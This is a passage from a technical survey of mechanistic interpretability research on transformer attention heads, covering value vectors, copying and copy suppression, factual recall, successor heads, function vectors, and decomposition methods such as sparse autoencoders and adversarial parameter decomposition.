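Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough to predict the next word. Sinks may also make it harder to extend a model to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues compared models with and without gates on a set of long-text tasks and found almost the same scores at 32,000 tokens, 79.8 and 79.5. After they changed the RoPE speeds to extend both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ordinary one 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the changed rotations, though they have no theoretical explanation for the difference.

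## What do values carry, and what does a head write?

The query affects how much of a value a head passes on, but not what the value contains. In a model with a causal mask, the value can't depend on later words, so the value at "Music" is the same in "Beats Music is owned by" as in "Beats Music was founded in".

A value need not describe its token, though. Its entries have no fixed meaning before W_O, and after W_O the result matters only if a later component uses it. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and the negative name movers both attend to "Mary", but the name movers raise its logit and the negative name movers lower it.

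### Weight multiplied by size

Until about 2020, most studies of what a head takes from a text looked only at attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head's output is a sum of vectors, each with its own length:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = W_O (W_V x + b_V)

"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes measuring a token's contribution by the length of a_ij f(x_j), where a_ij is the attention weight and f(x_j) is the token's value vector after multiplication by W_O. This equals the weight times the length of f(x_j). A token with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.14, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.4, nearly three times as much. The length of the value itself depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and measuring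 after W_O avoids this problem.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to the 144 heads of BERT-base, using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads attend heavily to commas, full stops and the special markers added to every text. These tokens generally contributed little when measured by weight and vector length together. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its vector.

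| Type of token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Marker that separates passages | −0.69 |
| Marker at the start of the text | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. This supported an earlier suggestion that a BERT head attends to separators when it has nothing to add. Later work found similarly small values at the attention sinks of newer models. For ordinary tokens, attention weight and vector length are almost unrelated.

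Word frequency affected the lengths much more than the attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly through shorter vectors, and much less through lower attention weights. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also found that weight and length together matched source words with their translations more accurately than weight alone.

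A vector's length doesn't show what information it carries. Two long vectors can cancel when added, and a long vector has no effect if it points in a direction that no later layer reads. To find out what a head writes, researchers have to trace its output further through the model.

### Copying

The simplest thing a head can write is a higher logit for the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues looked for this copying in the OV tables of a one-layer model without feedforward networks. The eigenvalue test they also applied to induction heads indicated that 10 of the model's 12 heads were mainly copying, and reading through the largest entries in the tables gave the same impression.

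As with the induction heads, positive eigenvalues indicate copying only on average. An invented table for two tokens gives an example.

| Attended token | Change in logit of A | Change in logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | −4 | +5 |

Both eigenvalues of this table are positive (1 and 3), but attending to A makes A less likely. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here −1 + 5 = 4, so a strong tendency to copy one token can hide the opposite tendency for another. Elhage and colleagues considered other measures, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but found none that fully captured copying. The measures did agree for these heads.

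Some of the copying was not literal. A tokenizer may treat "Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attended from "R" back to the single token "Ralph" and raised the logit for "alph", even though "alph" had not appeared before. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose pronouns and verb forms.

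Even when a head copies a token, it changes the information it moves, because the state at the attended position represents the token already there and the state at the query position has to represent the token that should come next. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the second "Aunt" with "Sally", the heads turn a feature for "Sally" into a feature for predicting "Sally" as the next token.

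Heads may also remove information. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads attend mostly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V, so these heads write roughly the opposite of what they read. The researchers suggest that this clears space in the residual stream for later layers, but they did not test it.

### Retrieving facts about a subject

The answer to "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple", which does not appear in the prompt. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J produce such answers. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

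The team first stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and these words mattered in earlier layers than the subject did. The last token therefore seems to collect information about the relation, such as ownership, before information about the subject.

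By the time the last token attends to the subject, the subject's state contains much more than its name. Geva and colleagues converted the state at the subject's last token into scores for the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final state. Nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Removing the output of the early feedforward layers at that position cut the share of these words by about 88%, while removing the output of attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

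Geva and colleagues then looked for where the right answer emerged. They counted an extraction whenever the top token in a layer's output to the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one feedforward layer did so for 31.3%. When the last token couldn't attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%.

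The heads did more than pass on the subject's most prominent attribute. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, but it ranked first in the output of the attention layer. Some of the association is in the heads' weights. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten tokens for part of the subject's name in at least one head's OV table. About 150 of GPT-2's 1,200 heads contained such links, and some contained hundreds. The percentages are approximate because these tables start from plain embeddings, whereas the heads read the enriched states.

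The value at the subject can't depend on a relation that comes later in the text, so no single head can return the owner for one question and the founding year for another. The relation can affect which heads attend to the subject, how strongly they do so, and what later layers do with the result. The model therefore has to use many heads to make the selection that a database would make within one record.

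The balance between stored content and head weights also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feedforward layers matter for storing facts in GPT-style models. But in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, it found factual associations concentrated more in attention.

### From Monday to Tuesday

Some heads attend to one item in a sequence and write the next. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched for them with eight kinds of ordered tokens, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. They calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one of these tokens:

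W_U W_O W_V F(W_E t)

Here W_E turns token t into its embedding, F is the model's first feedforward layer, and W_U turns the result into logits. A head passed the test for "Monday" if it raised the logit for "Tuesday" more than for any other day. Gould and colleagues called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

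They studied one of these heads, head 12.0 of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, in detail to find out what its input contains. A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the first feedforward layer found features that correspond to the last digit of a token's place in its sequence. One feature was active for "2", "32", "172", "February", "second" and "twelve". A linear classifier trained only on numerals to read the last digit was also right for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as months and ordinals.

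Changing these features changed what the head wrote. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They often failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head generally favours later items, a bias these features don't explain. Swaps did not work for days or letters.

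The head therefore reads a token's place in a sequence, in a form that many sequences share, and writes the next place. This also helped the model predict ordinary text. In 128 random passages, 38% of the head's reduction in prediction error came from cases where it attended to a token and the model had to predict that token's successor. The rest came from other behaviour, such as completing acronyms.

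### Writing against the attended token

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one of them, head 10.7, as a correction for too much copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and makes it less likely, which leaves more probability for "war".

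The OV table fits this account closely. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. The same was true in 78% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token in real text. The query represents a prediction. When McDougall and colleagues built the query from the output direction of a single token, the key that scored highest belonged to the same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. Matches were much less reliable when they built the query from the representation of a token in the text, so the head does not simply look for repeated words.

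To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else. They kept only the part of its output that lowered the attended token's own logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the model's original ones:

effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

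D_kept is the average difference from the original probabilities when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the difference when the head's direct effect is mean-ablated. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head could attend preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. Most of the effect that copy suppression doesn't explain therefore concerns the head's output.

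Copy suppression also causes part of the self-repair in the Mary and John task, because ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less copying to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair.

Heads can also reverse a meaning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "petit", features for smallness at one position lead to features for largeness at another. Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head h contributes to such a link:

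contribution of h = a_ij f_s f_t (d_tᵀ W_O W_V d_s)

The source feature s has strength f_s and direction d_s at the attended position j, and the target feature t has strength f_t and direction d_t at the query position i. The part in brackets depends only on the head's weights and measures how well the head converts s into t. A limited set of heads made most of the contributions from "small" to "large".

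A matrix can perform this reversal, turning "small" into "large" and "large" into "small", by flipping the sign of a direction that represents size. Adding a fixed vector v can't do both, because adding v twice would then have to change nothing, which means v would be zero. Kamath and colleagues tested these heads by changing their queries and keys on a single prompt, and they don't claim that the heads have the same role elsewhere. It remains unknown whether the heads reverse other adjectives.

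### Writing a task

After a few examples such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", a language model can give the opposite of a new word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small number of heads whose outputs represent the task the examples share.

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
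2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate anything.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for many tasks, select the heads with the largest average effect, and add up their average outputs for one task.

The sum is called a function vector. Todd and colleagues computed it from ten of GPT-J's 448 heads and from 100 heads in Llama 2 70B. They then added it to the last token's residual stream about a third of the way through the model, using prompts with either no examples or shuffled ones. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer after ten unshuffled examples.

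| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J rarely completes "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" with an opposite, but it did so 53% of the time when the vector for opposites was added.

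These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so an attention heat map would highlight "cold" and "small", although the heads' role is not to reproduce either word. Their output often favours words of the right type, such as words in the target language for a translation task, but Todd and colleagues could not rebuild a working function vector from that information alone. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers between these heads and the late layers carry out the task. In GPT-J, heads can write an instruction to find an opposite for later layers to carry out, whereas the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to write the opposite meaning themselves.

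Each example in a few-shot prompt contributes its own version of the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a vector from each example by stopping the last token from attending to the other examples. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in Gemma 2 2B. Some agreement is expected because a head's output is already a weighted sum of values. But the researchers used the same weights for every prompt in a batch, so the match didn't depend on adjusting the weights to each prompt.

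They also tested how the examples influence one another. An example such as a word paired with itself may fit several tasks, and the heads gave more attention to examples that fit only one. The researchers blocked information from passing between examples, then restored its effect in the queries and keys alone or in the values alone. Restoring it in the queries and keys improved the function vector most consistently, especially when some examples were ambiguous. Restoring it in the values had effects that varied more between tasks. Earlier examples therefore seem to help mostly by directing the heads' attention to the more useful later ones.

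*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) recovers function vectors from how far each head's output on a task departs from its usual output, without the patching experiments Todd and colleagues used to find them. Recovering the vectors by a second method is further evidence that they are a real feature of these models.

### Function vectors or induction heads?

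Olsson and colleagues attributed most in-context learning to induction heads, which copy tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked all heads on both behaviours, took the top 2% for each, and found no overlap in seven of the models and 5–15% in the rest. But the two kinds are related, since function-vector heads typically scored higher on the induction test than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector test.

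That relationship could have confounded earlier ablation studies, because removing induction heads also removes some heads that write function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated the top heads of each kind, except those that were also in the top 2% of the other kind, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

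The disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes mostly from what each study measured. Olsson and colleagues compared prediction error early and late in a text. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Repeated names and phrases make later text easier to predict, and a head that copies tokens helps predict them. Such a head helps much less with finding the opposite of a word that the examples don't contain.

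In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no induction head developed from a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help heads develop the more abstract behaviour. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain function-vector heads that never showed much induction.

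More recent work makes the contrast less sharp. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the heads that read from the examples as induction heads that match on a class feature. Such heads would fail a test that uses repeated random tokens, even though they find a match and copy what goes with it.

### Features in the output of attention layers

All these studies began with a behaviour that researchers already suspected. Sparse autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers can also find features that nobody was looking for. Kissane and colleagues trained them on several models with up to two billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, they covered every layer and could interpret about 80% of a random sample of features.

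The researchers found three families of features in every model they studied. Induction features predict a specific token, such as "board" after "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. Local context features stay active for a short stretch, for example until the end of a question. High-level context features indicate a subject, such as pets, and can stay active for most of a text. In GPT-2 small, the researchers also found features for successors, copy suppression and repeated tokens.

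Freezing the attention pattern let them trace each feature to particular heads and positions. If w_h is the part of the autoencoder's input weights that reads head h, the feature's strength before the autoencoder's cutoff at zero is, apart from a constant,

Σ_h Σ_j a_ij(h) w_hᵀ v_j(h)

The main source for the "board" feature was the earlier "board", which is consistent with simple copying. A context feature has no matching earlier word. For example, a head can attend to "dog" and "veterinary" and write a feature that represents text about pets, without making either word much more likely.

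He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for whole attention layers, made of thousands of small units. Each unit reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. In Pythia-160M, they found units for induction, successors and copy suppression, which supports earlier accounts of these behaviours in other models.

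Their results for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B show that one unit may carry little of the information about a token. For the prompt "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so it takes all three units to identify the number.

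Both methods depend on how well the features describe the layer's output. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that these outputs are concentrated in relatively few dimensions and argues that this makes it harder to train sparse autoencoders on them.

### How often does a head return the token's content?

These studies don't include a count of how many heads in a large model copy what they attend to, and the available figures depend on the model and the test. Ten of 12 heads passed the eigenvalue test in the one-layer model, where heads have to change the next-token logits directly because no later layer can process their output. In GPT-2 small, the average head copied attended names much less reliably than the name movers did. In models with many layers, probably only a minority of heads copy literally, though some specialise in it.

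The looser claim that a head moves some information from the tokens it attends to is accurate much more often. It covers attributes, successors, topics and function vectors, because in each case the output depends on the attended states. But the output may have little in common with the token itself. Strong attention to "Monday" could make "Monday" more likely, make it less likely, favour "Tuesday", or have almost no effect, and only the OV circuit and the layers after it determine which.

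## Does one head carry out one matching rule?

Researchers disagree about whether each head has one job, as names like "induction head" and "successor head" suggest. *HydraHead* (2026), which uses differences between heads to design a new attention architecture, treats heads as meaningful functional units and cites the circuit for the Mary and John sentences as evidence. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that sorting heads into named types hides how they relate to one another, and that one head can have several functions.

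Circuit studies rarely establish whether a head follows a single matching rule, because they start from a task and look for heads that affect performance on it. Kadem and Zheng cite a head in a four-layer transformer whose function changes with the context. Ablating such a head disrupts all its functions at once, which shows that the head matters but not what it does. Researchers also need to study how a head behaves on ordinary text not chosen for a particular task.

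### Years, long words and line breaks

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text. In May 2026 they reported on an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked only to tracking the width of the current line. On ordinary text, the head also did two other things.

| Behaviour | Query position | Key position |
|---|---|---|
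| Line width | A line break | An earlier line break |
| Years, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit | "776" in 1776 | "1" |
| Long words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

These behaviours could still come from one matching rule, because different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs for which the head wrote the most. They applied principal component analysis to the queries, keys and outputs to find the directions along which each set of vectors varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets.

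Luger and colleagues use this more to generate hypotheses than to test them, since the directions with the most variation may have little effect on attention. The clusters in the outputs are firmer evidence because, unlike the directions found for queries and keys, the outputs don't depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates. The researchers are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated behaviours, and the three behaviours account for most of the examples they saw. A more direct test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check whether together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this yet.

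The head's behaviour on years also had an unexpected limit. QK attributions paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the three digits that follow, which suggested a rule for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They had seen no sign in the attention patterns or the attributions that 1987 to 1999 would be different.

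A head can combine unrelated behaviours and still let later layers separate their outputs, because its output has many dimensions and each behaviour can use its own directions. A single feedforward neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers can distinguish its different meanings only by also using the outputs of other neurons.

### One loose template

Luger and colleagues also studied the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that most activated it were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters to suggest separate behaviours.

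QK attributions showed the same pattern in a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The head then copied what it attended to. But the features differed between contexts. The query feature for multiple-choice answers, for example, was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

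The head might therefore have one general rule, or many separate rules with the same form. To find out, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that produced similar keys. The closest matches were other features for relevant content, although they were nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. Features at right angles can produce the same key if, for example, W_K adds a state's two entries together, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both give 1. The researchers found the same pattern on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features that interacted most strongly with a year feature were all about years.

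This favours a single general rule, which is Luger and colleagues' best guess. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no precise description of the rule. A precise description would let them check every example in the sample and count the failures, but "relevant content" is so loose that it is hard to say what would count as a failure.

### Splitting the weights into smaller parts

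If heads are the wrong unit, researchers need a way to find better ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a method called adversarial parameter decomposition to look for them in the weights of a small language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts and a small remainder:

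W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + remainder

Each part has rank one, which means that it reads from a single direction, v_c, and writes along a single direction, u_c.

2. Train a separate network to predict how important each part is at each token. Its prediction, g_c, ranges from 0 (the model can do without the part here) to 1 (the model needs all of it).

3. Multiply each part by a number m_c between g_c and 1, run the model with the altered weights, and compare its predictions with the original ones. A part with g_c = 0 can stay, disappear or shrink by any amount.

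4. Choose some of these numbers at random, and choose others by searching for the combination that does the most damage. Train the parts and the importance predictions to keep the damage small while marking as few parts as possible as important.

The method is adversarial because it searches for damaging combinations. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a simpler test would classify both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the logit by 3, so this test classifies both as important.

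The method split the model's 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all six heads, so one part can read a single direction of the residual stream and contribute to every head's queries.

Bushnaq and colleagues could then divide each head's attention scores among pairs of query and key parts. The model uses RoPE, so the effect of a pair depends on the distance Δ between the tokens. Leaving out the remainders, the score in one head is

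√d_k s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b (v_a · x_i) (u_aᵀ R_Δ u_b) (v_b · x_j)

Here a runs over the query parts and b over the key parts, R_Δ is the rotation for distance Δ, and u_a and u_b include only this head's entries. The outer brackets measure how strongly each part responds to its token. The middle bracket depends only on the weights and the distance, and changing the head's coordinates does not affect it.

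Suppose u_a and u_b have length 1 and start 30 degrees apart, and the head turns its vectors by 30 degrees per token in the direction that first brings them together. The middle bracket is then 1 at a distance of one token, 0.87 at two and 0 at four. If the parts respond to their tokens with strengths 3 and 2, the pair adds 6, 5.2 and 0 to the dot product at those distances.

To compare pairs without choosing a text, the researchers multiplied the middle bracket by the lengths of v_a and v_b and gave it the sign it usually has when both parts matter. They also standardised the results within each head because each head has its own softmax.

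### Four pairs in one layer

Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the second attention layer, which has 15 active query parts, 48 key parts and 226 value parts. They examined four pairs of query and key parts in detail.

| Query part responds to | Key part responds to | Result | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | Attention to recent tokens, especially the previous one | Most, with head 1 the strongest |
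| Nearly every token | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | Attention to earlier boundaries in the text | Most, at different distances |
| Linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems" | "it" | Attention from "is" to "it" | Mainly head 3, with some in head 5 |
| Linking verbs | "there", "here" and "it" | Attention from "is" to "there" | Mainly head 3, with some in head 5 |

The query and key parts behind previous-token attention matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they carry almost no information about the text. Their interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Several heads share this pair, but the mechanism is otherwise close to that of Gemma 7B's previous-token head, which uses nearly constant queries and keys and a rotation that picks out the distance.

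Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. This test is much better evidence than the size of a part's weights in each head, which depends partly on the head's arbitrary scaling.

The heads seem to share a matching rule but move different information. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the directions the heads' OV circuits read from overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less, while the directions they wrote along overlapped slightly more. These differences were small, but they suggest that several heads attend to the previous token because one head can carry only part of the information at that position.

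The same query part also contributes to attention to boundaries when it is paired with a key part that matters at 16% of tokens. Head 4 can attend to punctuation many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to it only a few tokens back. The researchers suggest that this could help the model close brackets or track whether it is inside a quotation. In these heads, the two rules share a query part but differ in their keys and distance.

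The linking-verb part is much closer to a search query. It responds to the verb in both "she is" and "it is", but usually has an effect only in "it is", where an earlier key matches it. The search is crude, so a verb late in a passage may attend to an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence.

### What the decomposition leaves out

How much accuracy the model loses depends on how many of the parts remain. The table gives the model's average prediction error and the share of the original training that would have been enough to reach the same error.

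| Parts in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts together reproduce the model well, but the small set marked as important at each token reproduces it much less well. Some supposedly unimportant parts can also still change the output drastically. A search for damaging combinations of them raised the divergence from the original predictions to 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance to such searches would be too strict, because a search can exploit random noise in unused parts, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

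The test matters because a set of parts can seem to explain a prediction completely when it doesn't. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six parts by themselves raised this to 0.895, but when the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the remaining parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 parts held it at 0.443.

The six parts still show how the model divides some of the computation. One value part gives the next position the information that "princess" is female. The query and key parts involved are active on almost every token, so the model attends to "princess" here because it is the previous word, and only the value carries gender.

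### Are rules really spread across heads?

Attention layers may routinely split a single rule among several heads, as happens with the previous-token rule. In a preliminary 2025 report, *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in an 18-layer model. They trained 100,000-feature replacements for single attention layers. Each feature read information from one position and moved it to others using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret.

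Jermyn and colleagues called this significant evidence that models spread attention features across heads. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, wrote that they had no confirmed example of this in a real language model. The two statements are compatible because a flexible replacement usually fits better than a restricted one, and a better average fit does not identify any particular rule that needs several heads.

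Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The previous-token rule probably doesn't qualify, because attention to recent tokens is easy to see in each head.

He et al. found that about 25% of the small units in their replacement attention layers drew on several of the original heads. One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" after words such as "thank" when the same phrase has appeared before. It draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. Each of these is an induction head on its own, so this is also a case of heads sharing work rather than of a rule that can't be seen in either head alone.

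To replace the heads in each layer, He and colleagues used far more units than there were heads, about 6,000 for 12 heads in Pythia-160M and about 32,000 for 32 heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Only 64 or 128 units are active at each token. Each unit moves just one number from each position, but the researchers could not make the matching equally simple. Performance dropped significantly when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. The researchers therefore kept the full size and had groups of units share query and key weights, which left 96 separate matching circuits per layer in Pythia and 256 in Llama.

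Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble. They could not closely reproduce attention patterns using a reasonable number of pairs, each made of one query direction and one key direction. Nearly all of the contribution came from about 1,000 features for induction. One matching rule may therefore need many dimensions, since even simple induction has to tell thousands of possible tokens apart.

He et al. trained their units to minimise the squared error in each layer's output. The remaining errors correlate with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same computation. Most of the units were inactive, and early attempts to find units that feed one another's queries or keys failed.

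OpenMOSS, which developed these units, announced complete replacement models in February 2026, according to its *Llamascopium*. These models combine the attention units with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for feedforward layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace them in Qwen3-1.7B and see which query and key feature pairs lead a unit to attend to a position.

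### Signals between heads

Another approach is to keep the original model and study the signals that pass between its components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that most signals that directed a head's attention used only one direction of its QK matrix. Tracing these signals gave an average of 154 connections for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 under an earlier version of the method.

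The method doesn't replace any part of the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Its main drawback is that many signals are hard for people to understand. In Pythia-160M, 50% of signals passed the automated interpretability test, and in Gemma 2 2B, 31% did, both lower than in GPT-2 small. The method also does not trace what causes a feedforward layer to write a signal.

The signals show that a head can stay in a circuit while its matching rule changes. In GPT-2 small, for example, the matching rule of name mover 9.9 changes with the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some signals between components were specific to one language.

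### Writing the rules out

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to describe attention heads as lists of explicit rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small. For each output feature, they then searched for pairs of key and query features that would activate it. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" when "if" has appeared earlier.

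About 100 such rules described most features well, though the descriptions were worse in later layers. A single head has many output features, so describing it fully could take thousands of rules. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the 100 extracts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all. It left out weak activations. It also measured only how well the rules predict a feature, not how well a model would predict text with the rules in place of its heads.

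Some features also depend on what is absent. One activates on "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" appears in the text. The token "twitter" draws attention away from "://", and its value lowers the feature's strength. For example, if "://" has a score of 2 and a value of 1, and a neutral token has a score and value of 0, the feature's strength is 0.88. Adding "twitter", with a score of 3 and a value of −0.5, lowers it to −0.09, which the autoencoder's cutoff sets to zero.

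Friedman and colleagues found possible rules of this kind for at least a quarter of features, even in the first layer. To check the effect, they added distracting words to the start of real extracts, and the features weakened with each added copy. They also found a few features that depend on counts, such as one that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times. A researcher who looks only at the texts that activate a feature most would probably miss the absence rules, because those texts usually don't contain the distracting word.

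### Training models to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the model to make it easier to understand. They gave each connection between two tokens a gate, which is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j). A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero without raising the others, so a head whose gates are all closed writes nothing. Training then reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction error near a chosen target.

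| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after further training | 3.50 | 2.29 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, which correspond to perplexities about 2% and 4% higher than the original's. Running the parameter decomposition with only its important parts raised perplexity much more, although the models and texts differ.

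The circuits became simpler too. Accounting for 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a task that repeats a string of letters required 61 heads in the original model and nine in the sparse version. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. On other standard circuit-finding tasks, including versions of the Mary and John task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

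Draye and colleagues also trained small models to add two-digit numbers. With the penalty on connections, the model attended first to the digits it had to add and then to the carried digit, if there was one. Without the penalty, the model spread the same information over many positions. Both models gave correct sums, so a model can have an untidy attention pattern even when the task doesn't need one.

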